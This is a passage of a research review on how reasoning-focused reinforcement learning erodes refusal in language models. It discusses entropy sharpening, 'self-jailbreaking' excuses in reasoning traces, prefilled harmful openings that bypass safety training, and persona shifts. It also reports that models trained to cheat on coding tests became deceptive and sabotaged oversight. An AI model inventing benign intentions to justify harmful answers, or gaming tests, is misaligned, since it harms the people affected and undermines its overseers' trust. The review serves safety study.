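|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4% |
| 30% | 16% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 70% | 84% | 49% |
| 90% | 99% | 79% |

Entropy collapse alone therefore predicts that low refusal rates will fall and high ones will rise, rather than that refusal will fall generally. For prompts that the starting model refuses 30% of the time, entropy collapse and a general fall in refusal predict almost the same result, so finding fewer refusals on borderline prompts doesn't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ on prompts that the starting model usually refuses. Safety-trained models refuse most plainly harmful requests, and entropy collapse should make those refusals more reliable.

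Sharpening also can't more than double the rate of harmful compliance, either on a single prompt or on average across prompts. It raises the rate only on prompts where the model already complied more than 50% of the time, and no rate can exceed 100%. A model that complied with under 5% of harmful requests would therefore stay under 10%. Sharpening alone can't produce the rates above 60% that Yong and Bach measured, whatever kind of training was responsible.

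This calculation treats refusing and complying as single outcomes, but each covers many possible texts, and the effect of sharpening, even on a minority response, depends on how the model's probability is spread over those texts. Refusals tend to be short and formulaic, while harmful answers can differ in many ways. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the time, spread evenly over 10 wordings, and complies 70% of the time, spread evenly over 1,000. If sharpening squares the probability of each complete text and renormalizes, refusal rises to about 95%, because each refusal was much more likely than any single compliant answer. The limit above could fail in the opposite case, where compliant responses are less varied than refusals.

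### Existing results on refusal

Cho and colleagues evaluated six reinforcement learning runs. Harmful compliance rose in the four that started from a low rate and fell in the two that started from about 60%. The averages therefore moved toward the middle, which doesn't look like polarization.

Average compliance rates can't rule out sharpening. Suppose a model always refuses 80% of harmful prompts and complies with the other 20% in 70% of its samples, so its overall compliance rate is 14%. Squaring and renormalizing the probabilities of refusal and compliance on each prompt leaves the first group unchanged but raises compliance in the second to 84%, which brings the overall rate to 16.9%. The compliance rate of Cho and colleagues' 7B instruct model rose from 14.5% to 16.9% after GRPO on math. This average doesn't show whether the model's responses became more consistent on a few prompts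 where they had varied or shifted slightly on all prompts.

The entropy studies above tested models on math, code, science questions and instruction following, and used reasoning benchmarks to evaluate methods for preserving entropy. They didn't measure refusal on harmful prompts, so they don't test the minority-mode hypothesis, even though the decline in entropy on math is among the best-documented effects of reasoning RL.

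### A test of the hypothesis

A direct test would train a safety-trained model such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same math problems in three ways: with plain GRPO, with a bonus that holds entropy at its starting level, and with a negative bonus that speeds up entropy collapse. Jin and colleagues have already used all three on math. Comparing checkpoints with similar math accuracy would separate the effect of entropy from the effect of learning to solve problems. Each method would need several runs, since any two runs could differ by chance.

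The researchers would then draw at least 64 responses to each of several hundred harmful prompts, before and after training. The prompts should range from requests that the starting model nearly always refuses to ones that it usually answers. For each prompt, the quantity of interest is the log-odds of refusing, and a simple model relates its values before and after training:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\rho_{\text{after}}) = \alpha + \gamma\,\mathrm{logit}(\rho_{\text{before}})$$

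If sharpening explains the lost refusals, the slope $\gamma$ should be above 1 and the intercept $\alpha$ near zero, and the slope should return to about 1 when training preserves entropy. If a general shift toward attempting requests explains them, the intercept should be negative and the slope near 1. If the intercept is just as negative in the runs that preserved entropy, entropy collapse isn't the reason for the lost refusals.

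Sampling noise could hide the result. With 64 responses, a refusal rate of 50% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Noise in the starting rates also makes the fitted slope too small. A model that accounts for the number of refusals and samples on each prompt would reduce this problem. It would also handle prompts with no refusals or only refusals, for which the observed log-odds are infinite.

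Sampling from the starting model at a temperature of 0.5 is a first check that requires no training. This squares the probability of every possible next token and rescales the results. If refusals don't become rarer at that temperature on the prompts where reasoning RL later removes them, simple sharpening is an unlikely cause of their removal.

The experiment should also test whether the entropy-preserving methods weaken refusal. If a method makes output on harmful prompts more varied than it was before training, refusals that were nearly certain could become less so. For example, taking the square roots of the refusal and compliance probabilities, instead of squaring them, and rescaling them to sum to 1 lowers a refusal rate of 99% to 91%. The run with the higher clipping limit ended with more entropy on math than the model had before training, so this is worth checking before anyone recommends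 such methods for protecting refusal.

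## Reasoning traces: assumed intentions, persona and output format

In the reasoning it writes before a harmful answer, a model often assumes that the user has a good reason for asking, although the user gave none. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because these assumptions resemble the excuses people put into prompts to get around safety training.

### Excuses in the reasoning text

Yong and Bach describe six types of excuse. The model may assume that the user has benign intentions, for example as a security professional testing a store's defenses. It may treat the request as hypothetical, fictional or educational. It may also suppose that answering would lead to a good outcome, or that the user lives somewhere with different laws. They manually classified 100 traces from five models. Benign intentions, hypothetical settings and good outcomes were among the most common, though the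 mix varied between models.

To count the excuses, the researchers gave GPT-5 each trace as a numbered list of sentences and asked it to identify the ones in which the model justified fulfilling the request. They checked its labels against their own on 250 traces containing nearly 8,300 sentences. When GPT-5 found an excuse in a trace, it was right 93.9% of the time, and it found 93.0% of the traces that had one. It was slightly less accurate on individual sentences, with an F1 score (which accounts for both false alarms and misses) of 89.7%.

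Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of harmful answers followed a trace with at least one excuse. Yong and Bach acknowledge that other mechanisms may explain the rest. Most of the nine models learned at least partly from another model's traces, so the range mainly describes distilled models.

The excuses don't seem to be copied from the training data. Yong and Bach did not find "maybe the user", "hypothetical", "fiction", "education" or "curious" in the roughly 1,000 examples used to train s1.1, although its traces on harmful requests often contain such words. The model may have learned a more general habit of considering alternatives. Its published traces are full of "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which are useful in math, where it helps to consider other readings of a problem. On a harmful request, the same habit could lead it to consider other readings of the user's purpose. If this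 guess is right, the starting model should produce similar excuses when a prompt tells it to reason in this style.

The excuses can also affect models that never had reasoning training. When Yong and Bach added excuse sentences from s1.1-7B to harmful prompts, the prompts got past the safety training of the model s1.1-7B was trained from and of a model from another family. In that test the excuse was part of the user's message, so the model had some reason to treat it as information about the user, whereas in self-jailbreaking the model supplies that information itself.

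### Recognition of harm

In more than 85% of the traces with an excuse, the model also recognized that the request was harmful or illegal. This figure is less informative than it looks because the instructions to GPT-5 defined an excuse as a sentence in which the model clearly understands that the request is harmful and justifies fulfilling it anyway. A trace in which the model never noticed the harm would rarely count as having an excuse.

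A separate test avoids this circularity. Yong and Bach added a question to each StrongREJECT prompt, asking whether it was safe or unsafe. They report results for three models (s1.1, a distilled Llama model and Phi-4-mini-reasoning), none of which was trained by reinforcement learning alone. The models classified 95% to 99% of the prompts correctly. But every prompt in StrongREJECT is harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. Adding harmless prompts on similar topics would show whether the models can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

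Yong and Bach argue that self-jailbreaking differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases an old behavior, because the models still recognize that the requests are harmful. But models can keep this ability after other kinds of training too. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports fine-tuning three models on 300 harmful requests with harmful responses, without any reasoning training. The models then complied with the vast majority of harmful requests, yet a classifier could still separate harmful from benign requests almost perfectly using the models' late-layer activations. The ability to recognize harm is therefore compatible with several explanations for lost refusals and doesn't favor self-jailbreaking over the others.

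### Why an excuse may not be the cause

When a harmful answer follows an excuse, the excuse may be a rationalization rather than the cause of the answer. The model's activations may already favor complying once it has read the prompt, and an excuse is a natural way to connect a remark that something is illegal with instructions for doing it. In that case, preventing the excuse would change the reasoning text but not the answer.

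Excuses also appear before safe answers. When Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with added examples of safety reasoning, the new model rarely gave harmful answers, but about 37% of its safe responses still had an excuse in the trace. For harmful answers from the original models, the share was 20% to 60%. An excuse is therefore not sufficient for compliance, nor is it necessary, because many harmful answers had none.

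A better measure would compare how often excuses precede harmful answers and refusals within the same model. Even a large difference wouldn't show that excuses cause harmful answers, because requests that are easy to read as innocent could lead to more of both.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) points out that in reinforcement learning, a reward for the final answer puts no direct pressure on the wording of the reasoning, so the language can drift and terms can change meaning. Supervised training keeps the wording close to that of the example traces. After long reinforcement learning, a phrase such as "for educational purposes" may no longer have its ordinary meaning. Checking GPT-5's labels against human labels wouldn't detect such a change, because people also read the words in their ordinary sense.

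Traces still have some influence on whether a model refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that fixing the trace makes a model much more consistent in whether it refuses. Yong and Bach found that excuses in the trace shift the model's activations toward compliance, while replacement sentences do not. But establishing a cause requires interventions like these, not just reading the traces.

### The persona that solves problems

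If math training replaces a cautious assistant persona with a problem-solving one, the model's reasoning about a harmful request should read like the start of a worked solution. The published s1.1 traces fit this description. The model typically restates the request as its own task, with words such as "I need to figure out how to", and sometimes then breaks it into steps. In one trace, it writes as if it were the user and invents a friend who keeps asking it for ideas.

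Because s1.1 is a distilled model, it could have copied this manner from its training examples. Yong and Bach also publish a trace from UniReason, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone, and it reads more like a chat assistant's reply. It contains a note that the request is illegal in many places, general ideas offered for educational purposes, and a reminder to follow the law. The trace shows that a model can comply without sounding like a problem solver, though one example doesn't show how UniReason usually reasons.

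Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant persona in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 characters and recorded its average activations for each character. They defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average over the characters to the default assistant's activations. They also had the models play a character in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The farther the first turn was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model answered harmfully in the second, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end.

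These results support the idea that persona affects refusal, but they don't suggest that math would move a model away from its assistant persona. The characters nearest the assistant end included analysts, examiners, engineers and reviewers. Conversations about coding kept the models close to their default persona, while conversations about emotional distress or the model's own nature moved them away from it. A model solving a math problem is therefore probably already in its assistant persona, which GRPO would reinforce. Lu and colleagues didn't compare models before and after reasoning RL, so training could still change the persona in ways they didn't measure.

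Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, studied which styles a correctness reward favors. They derive the optimal policy for a single problem $x$ with a KL penalty, assuming that the model first picks a style $s$ and then reasons in that style. Each style keeps its starting probability multiplied by a factor proportional to

$$1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,\mu(s,x)$$

where $\mu(s,x)$ is the starting model's success rate in that style. When $\beta$ is small, the factor is almost proportional to the success rate, which limits how much styles can shift. Suppose the starting model uses a cautious style half of the time and solves 75% of problems in it, and uses a blunt style the other half of the time and solves 90%. The odds of the blunt style rise by a factor of 1.2, so the cautious style's share falls only from 50% to about 45%. A style that never solves the problem, for example because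 it always declines, disappears almost completely.

Cho and colleagues' formula would multiply the odds by 4.5 in this example if $\beta$ were 0.1. The formula assumes a fixed success rate for each path, so the model can earn more reward only by switching paths. In Oh and colleagues' derivation, the model can also learn to reason correctly in its existing style. Neither result extends to harmful requests outside the training set.

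Oh and colleagues also provide the closest test of how a task-only reward affects persona. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on grade-school math and measured how well it stayed in an assigned character on PersonaGym, a role-play benchmark. GRPO lowered the score from 3.19 to 3.06, and supervised training on worked solutions to the same problems lowered it to 2.53. GRPO with randomly assigned personas in the training prompts raised it to 3.41, so a model can learn math from a task-only reward without scoring lower on PersonaGym.

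This GRPO run was light, raising accuracy on grade-school math from 83.5% to 86.1%. The role-play benchmark measures how well the model plays assigned characters, not whether its default persona still refuses harmful requests. But a large change in persona would probably have shown up in the benchmark, as it did after supervised training.

### Rewards for good work, bad work and cheating

Much of the research on personas studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists other causes, including harmful medical and financial advice and cheating during reinforcement learning. These experiments show that narrow training can have broad effects, but most provide little evidence about the effects of rewarding correct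 answers.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) is more useful because it compares rewards for good and bad work. The researchers continued the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3-mini on coding tasks and on questions about health, law and car maintenance, using one grader that rewarded inaccurate responses and another that rewarded accurate ones. Models rewarded for inaccurate responses became increasingly misaligned, and some of their traces mentioned a different persona, such as a "bad boy". Such personas came up on far fewer prompts in models rewarded for accurate responses.

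Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters and that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers. By the same reasoning, a reward for correct math should strengthen competent ones, most of whom are presumably not malicious. Supervised training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code.

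However, their main test measures malicious or illegal suggestions, not refusal. Its 44 prompts include questions about making money quickly and about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A model with a competent, obliging persona could do well on this test and still help more often with harmful requests. That kind of persona is a more plausible explanation for lost refusals than a malicious one.

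Cheating is harder to classify because a developer can reward it by accident. A program that passes weak tests without solving the problem earns the same reward as a correct one. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, although they scored 0% on the main misalignment test. A coding run whose tests are easy to cheat should therefore be grouped with these experiments, even if its reward was meant to be task-only. Math problems whose answers are hard to guess offer fewer chances to cheat.

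Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested several versions of the OLMo 3 7B base model, each trained with reinforcement learning for a different purpose. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The rate fell to 35.1% after training on math, 25.7% after training on code and 10.3% after training on instruction following, but was 55.7% in a general-purpose version. On a second set, AILuminate, math training raised the rate from 35.4% to 39.2%.

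The models started from a base model, so the results can't show a loss of trained refusals. The runs also differ in both data and objectives. Still, the results suggest that what a reward reinforces can matter a great deal. Learning math changed the rate by only about 4 points, up on one set and down on the other.

### Thinking on and off

The format explanation concerns the layout of the response rather than the character it expresses. One part of it is easy to test in Qwen3 models because a setting in the prompt turns the thinking block on or off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues measured the share of unsafe final answers in both modes. The log-odds in the table are calculated from their rates.

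| Qwen3 model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | 0.2 |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | 0.4 |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 0.2 |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 0.1 |

The increases were statistically significant for the three smaller models when the researchers compared the same prompts in both modes. All four models were distilled from larger Qwen3 models, so the test measures the effect of a thinking block in distilled models. The shifts are similar in size to those Cho and colleagues measured after GRPO in safety-trained models, and far smaller than the shift of more than 3 implied by Yong and Bach's results. Thinking alone doesn't cause a collapse in refusal in these models, but it could have a larger effect in a model that never learned to refuse after thinking.

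Other studies find no consistent effect. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that non-compliance differed by at most 1.5 percentage points with and without thinking in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Thinking changed how Qwen3-32B refused more than how often, with bare refusals falling from 18.3% to 8.9% and refusals that gave an ethical reason rising from 75.4% to 82.9%. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that thinking made the smallest Qwen3 model and the 235B model riskier, but made mid-sized ones safer.

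Turning thinking off may not stop a model from reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062 tokens on competition math problems with thinking off and 11,394 with it on. On another math set, *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) counted 113 reflective tokens in Qwen3-8B's answers with thinking off and none in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's. If the same happens on harmful requests, comparing the two modes underestimates the effect of reasoning.

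Forcing the thinking block to be empty is a stronger intervention. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) describes doing this by starting the response with an opening marker followed immediately by a closing one. A milder version fills the block with a short statement saying that the model can answer without much thought. *SafeChain* (2025) reports that both changes made R1 models safer than their default format, and that the empty block worked best. Yong and Bach attribute this result to the absence of reasoning that could lead the model away from refusing.

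But making the models think for longer than usual also made them safer, so the amount of reasoning can't be the whole explanation. *SafeChain* suggests that longer reasoning gives the model a chance to reconsider an unsafe plan. These results also don't isolate the effect of a task-only reward, because DeepSeek-AI made the smaller R1 models by distillation and trained R1 itself partly on safety scores.

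### Templates and system prompts

A chat template marks where the user's message ends and the model's response begins. Safety training normally uses this template, so refusal may come to depend on it. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared distillation on benign data with and without the chat template. Harmful compliance rose faster and further with the template. The difference remained when the researchers tested the models in other formats, so the training format had changed the models themselves and not only created a mismatch between training and testing. The paper suggests that benign responses in the chat format overwrite the link between that format and refusal, and recommends training without the template even if the finished model will use it.

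It is unclear whether reasoning RL has the same effect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) gives a reason to expect a weaker one. It describes fine-tuning a model on its own answers and concludes that the loss of safety comes from new content rather than from fine-tuning itself. GRPO also trains a model on its own responses. Training one safety-trained model on the same math problems with and without the chat template could settle the question.

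Yang and colleagues ran the closest test of a format change after training on a task-only reward. Requiring responses to begin with a search weakened refusals more in their trained search agents than in the starting models. Cho and colleagues tested the prompt template only on the trained 32B model, so their results don't show whether training made the model more sensitive to format.

The persona explanation also predicts that a system prompt describing a careful assistant would restore refusals lost in training. Such a prompt may make any model refuse more often, so the test must include both the starting model and the trained one. If the persona explanation is right, the prompt should increase the log-odds of refusal more in the trained model. An equal increase in both would be a general effect of the prompt, not a repair specific to the training. A system prompt about an unrelated role,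 such as a travel guide, would control for the effect of adding any system prompt.

This test would need many responses to detect changes as small as those in Cho and colleagues' runs. If training raises harmful compliance from about 14.5% to 16.9%, showing that the prompt removes this difference would take roughly 3,500 independent responses from each model under each prompt. UniReason would be easier to test first because it complied with at least 60% of Yong and Bach's requests. A few hundred responses would be enough to show whether a system prompt restores most of its refusals. Finding out whether training had removed those refusals would still require a comparison with the correct starting model.

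## Resampling experiments: when the model decides to refuse

An excuse in a model's reasoning can precede a harmful answer without causing it. Resampling can test whether the reasoning affects the answer. Researchers keep the prompt and part of the reasoning fixed, let the model write the rest many times, and count how often it refuses. If the refusal rate changes when they keep different reasoning, the reasoning affects the outcome, because the prompt and the weights stay the same.

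These experiments are most relevant to the displacement hypothesis, which holds that safety training taught models to refuse at the start of a response, where a thinking block now appears. The hypothesis builds on a finding about older chat models.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) uses the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that changes a model's output mainly in its first few tokens. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Such an opening is almost enough to make a response safe, even in a model with no safety training. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot".

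Llama-2-7B-Chat lost much of its safety when Qi and colleagues wrote the start of a harmful answer and let the model continue. It produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens and 57.0% when given 40. The chat and base models' next-token predictions along harmful answers differed most in the first few tokens and much less after that.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to gaps in safety training. People don't write example conversations in which an assistant starts explaining a burglary and then refuses. During reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on 256 such recoveries, mixed with ordinary instructions, the rate after 40 harmful tokens fell to 4.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) later found that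 depth also varies with the training method. It measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe response. Between tokens 20 and 100, a staged version of preference training averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard version.

Supervised training on harmless data can also disturb the first tokens of a response. A chat model assigns high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", so training examples that start directly with the answer produce large gradients on the first tokens. Qi and colleagues found that harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps of training on summaries, and had reached only 25.5% when training ended after more than 600 steps. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps kept final harmful compliance at 3.8%. Training on grade-school math raised it only to 3.3%, even without the gradual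 increase in learning rate.

This mechanism should be weaker in reasoning RL, because the model's own responses usually begin with tokens to which it already assigns high probability. If reasoning RL weakens refusal through the first tokens, it more likely does so by changing what the model writes there.

### What a thinking block would displace

A thinking block about how to carry out a harmful request resembles the harmful openings that Qi and colleagues supplied, except that the model wrote it. The model may then comply if safety training never taught it to refuse after such text.

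But the reply starts when the thinking block ends, so the model might only be postponing its refusal until then. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal assessment of harm is clearest at the tokens that mark the start of an assistant's turn, even when researchers insert those tokens deep inside a response. The marker that closes a thinking block could have a similar effect.

The hypothesis also assumes that the starting model had learned to refuse. Many of the experiments below use distilled Llama and Qwen models that were trained from base models. These experiments can show where in a trace the outcome is settled, but not whether adding the block removed an earlier habit of refusing.

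### Fixing the whole trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the trace influences refusal at all. For this test, they added 500 borderline prompts to their main set of 1,946 because some models refused most of the main set. For each prompt, a model wrote five traces and then five answers for each trace. The researchers compared the standard deviation of the compliance scores across all 25 answers with the average standard deviation among answers that shared a trace.

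| Model | Training | Mean compliance score | Spread for the same prompt | Spread for the same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reinforcement learning with a safety judge | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

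Fixing the trace roughly halved the spread in the two DeepSeek models and almost eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B. Part of the reduction comes from the smaller samples, since the standard deviation of five answers tends to be lower than that of 25. If a model complied with a request in 10% of samples regardless of the trace, the measured spread would still fall by about a third. Qwen3-8B's drop of 38% is weak evidence that the trace affects compliance, but GPT-OSS-20B's drop of 93% is far too large to be explained by sample size.

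The trace's influence is easier to see on individual prompts. For a request about identity theft and stolen credit cards, the distilled Llama model wrote five traces and then ten answers to each. It refused in all ten answers after three of the traces and complied in all ten after the other two. The traces differed only in their sampled words, so the model's state after reading the prompt can't have determined whether it refused.

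A model that always refuses a prompt is harder to interpret. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that it may have decided to refuse before the trace began, or it may reach the same conclusion in every trace.

### The first sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for where in the trace the outcome is settled by keeping the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. From each point, the model wrote the rest of the trace and the answer ten times. They used 32 prompts per model, drawn from those where different traces led to opposite outcomes but repeated answers to the same trace agreed. The results therefore describe how the trace affects the outcome on prompts where it has an effect, but not how common such prompts are.

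In the distilled Llama model, the spread fell sharply near the start of the trace, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually over the whole trace.

The researchers then gave the Llama model opening sentences from its own traces and generated 15 completions from each. They did the same with the distilled Qwen model, still using the Llama model's sentences. The scores below run from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance.

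| Request | Wording of the first sentence | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit" it | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Identity theft | "someone is asking me how to commit" it | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Hoax website | "I need to create" one | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Hoax website | "the user is asking me to create" one | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eco-terrorism plan | "I've been given this task" | 0.93 | 1.00 |
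| Eco-terrorism plan | "someone is asking" for one | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The same pattern holds across the six requests for which Yamaguchi and colleagues published openings. In nine of the openings, the model describes someone else as asking for harmful help, and none of these scored above 0.07 in the Llama model or 0.15 in the Qwen model. Openings in which the model treats the request as its own task generally scored much higher, but they ranged from 0.18 to 0.99 in the Llama model, so the framing isn't the only influence.

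This result gives the persona explanation some causal support, at least in distilled models. Traces from s1.1 often restate a harmful request as the model's own problem, and here researchers changed that framing without changing the weights. The result also suggests that refusal in the distilled Llama model depends on the first sentence of the reasoning trace, much as it depended on openings like "I cannot" in older chat models.

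Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both distilled models inherited these associations from DeepSeek-R1, though they didn't test R1 itself. They also suggest that a distilled model may learn to imitate deliberation without using it to decide, which could explain why GPT-OSS-20B takes longer to settle on a decision. But GPT-OSS-20B is also larger and had explicit safety training, so comparing it with the distilled models can't isolate the effect of a task-only reward.

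### The first fifth of the trace

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) conclude in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that thinking contributes little to the decision whether to refuse. They tested Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning. Microsoft trained Phi-4-Reasoning with supervised learning alone, while Olmo's training ended with reinforcement learning after supervised and preference stages.

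The test set had 2,500 harmful prompts, most of which disguise the request to get around safety training, and 2,885 harmless prompts that look harmful. Ri and colleagues chose difficult prompts because some of the models already refused nearly every prompt in standard sets. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts and GPT-OSS-20B with 26.5%. Four classifiers labeled each final answer.

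For each prompt, the model wrote eight traces. The researchers cut each trace to its first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, or kept all of it, and sampled eight final answers from each version. If $q$ is the share of refusals among the eight answers, their measure of disagreement is the average of

$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Eight fair coin flips would average 0.875. In all four models, the average was below 0.2 after the first 20% of the trace, and it fell further as the researchers kept more of the trace. An average of 0.2 could mean that about 23% of the shortened traces left both outcomes equally likely and the rest fully determined the outcome, or that nearly all of them left a small chance of the other outcome.

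Ri and colleagues also looked for switches between refusal and compliance within the trace. Three language models labeled each sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral, for four traces on each of 500 prompts. Only 15% to 34% of traces, depending on the model, switched at least once. The researchers then sampled 100 answers from just before and just after each switch. Between 71% and 92% of switches did not significantly change the refusal rate. About three quarters of switches occurred when at least 95% of the answers already agreed.

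The exceptions show that reasoning can change the outcome. Among the switches that significantly affected the refusal rate, 87% to 98% moved it in the direction of the new text. Among these significant switches, a turn toward refusal usually made the model refuse more often.

### Thinking on and off

Ri and colleagues then compared 32 responses to each prompt with thinking and 32 without. For each set, they labeled the prompt by whether the model refused it in more than half of the responses. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same label with and without thinking, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful.

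The effect of thinking may still matter. Changes on 3% to 30% of prompts could be as large as the effects of reasoning RL on refusal, since harmful compliance rose by at most 4 points in the safety-trained models that Cho and colleagues tested. Majority labels also miss changes in refusal rate that don't cross 50%. For example, a prompt keeps its label if the model refuses in 18 of 32 responses without thinking and 31 of 32 with thinking.

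Thinking tended to increase compliance with both harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning. This fits the displacement hypothesis and agrees with the modest increases in unsafe answers that Latif and colleagues found in small Qwen3 models. In GPT-OSS-20B, thinking tended to increase refusal on both kinds of prompt, as we would expect if much of that model's safety training takes effect inside the thinking block.

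Ri and colleagues found the same directions when they varied the length of the trace. Extending the trace past its natural stopping point changed little.

### How far the two studies agree

Both studies find that a fixed trace largely determines whether the model refuses, and that an early part of the trace is often enough to determine it. Their results seem to differ for GPT-OSS-20B, where Yamaguchi and colleagues saw the outcome settle gradually and Ri and colleagues saw little disagreement after the first fifth of the trace.

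The choice of prompts could explain this. Yamaguchi and colleagues followed only prompts where the reasoning decided the outcome, while Ri and colleagues averaged over all of their prompts. On the full set that Yamaguchi and colleagues used, GPT-OSS-20B's spread was only 0.045 before they fixed any reasoning. We would get the same value if the model refused half the time on 9% of prompts and treated each of the others the same way every time. The average disagreement would then be low from the beginning, even if the reasoning decided the outcome on every prompt where the model's decision varied.

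The studies also seem to differ in what the model does after the cut. Yamaguchi and colleagues let it write the rest of the trace. Ri and colleagues describe sampling final answers from the shortened trace, which suggests that the model had to answer immediately. If so, agreement after 20% of the trace shows that the text so far determines the answer the model would give if it stopped there. Further reasoning could still change that answer, and the rise in compliance with longer traces suggests that it sometimes does.

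The two sets of results are compatible if, for most prompts, the outcome is the same whatever the trace, while for a minority it depends on the sampled reasoning. Ri and colleagues also predict the outcome quite accurately from activations at the first token of the trace. Such a prediction can be accurate on average even if the sampled reasoning decides the outcome for that minority.

Early settling is ambiguous evidence for the displacement hypothesis. It would occur if the opening of the trace had taken over the role of the opening of the answer, but also if the prompt had mostly determined the outcome before the trace began. Changing the opening of the trace helps to separate these possibilities.

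### Forcing a different opening

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, sampled many responses to harmful requests from the distilled Llama-8B and Qwen-7B models. The vast majority started with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused. In one measurement, these two words had nearly all of the probability (0.55 and 0.45) at the last layer.

An affirmative opener therefore doesn't show that the model has decided to comply. All the openings in the table of first sentences above also began with "Okay" or "Alright", and they led to scores from 0.00 to 1.00. Ri and colleagues likewise found that the first word of the trace barely helped predict refusal in three of their four models.

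Yang, Yu and colleagues trace the model's opening word to words in the prompt that set a task. They estimated how much each word of the prompt contributed to the model's preference for "Okay" over "Sorry". In the reasoning models, the most influential task word or formatting token, such as "Write" or a line break, had more than three times the influence of the most influential harmful word. In chat models from the same families, the ratio was about 2. This looks like a disposition to attempt the task that is already present at the first token. But the ratio was almost the same before eventual refusals (3.28) as before harmful answers (3.50), so it explains the opening word better than it explains whether the model eventually refuses.

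Forcing the reasoning trace to start with the single word "Safety" cut harmful compliance on the StrongREJECT prompts from 49.2% to 20.1% in the distilled Qwen model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the distilled Llama model. Longer openings were not reliably better. With "Let's think about safety first.", compliance was 24.6% in the Qwen model and 10.5% in the Llama model.

The experiment shows that the first word of the trace can strongly affect the outcome, but it doesn't explain why. Starting with "Safety" both removes the affirmative opener and introduces the topic. A neutral word such as "The" would have separated the two effects, but all the forced openings mentioned safety. The sentences from Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that content matters more than the opener, because they changed the outcome while keeping "Okay".

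A safety opening also makes models refuse harmless requests. Yang, Yu et al. and Ri et al. both tested the full phrase on harmful prompts and on harmless ones that resemble them. The table gives the rates without and with the phrase, and the resulting drop in the log-odds of complying, calculated from their figures.

| Model and study | Harmful requests answered | Drop in log-odds | Harmless requests refused | Drop in log-odds |
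|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama-8B (Yang, Yu and colleagues) | 37.3% → 10.5% | 1.6 | 5.2% → 22.4% | 1.7 |
| Distilled Qwen-7B (Yang, Yu and colleagues) | 49.2% → 24.6% | 1.1 | 13.2% → 38.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B (Yang, Yu and colleagues) | 5.8% → 0.3% | 3.0 | 1.6% → 6.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B (Ri and colleagues) | 86.9% → 68.2% | 1.1 | 6.0% → 13.5% | 0.9 |
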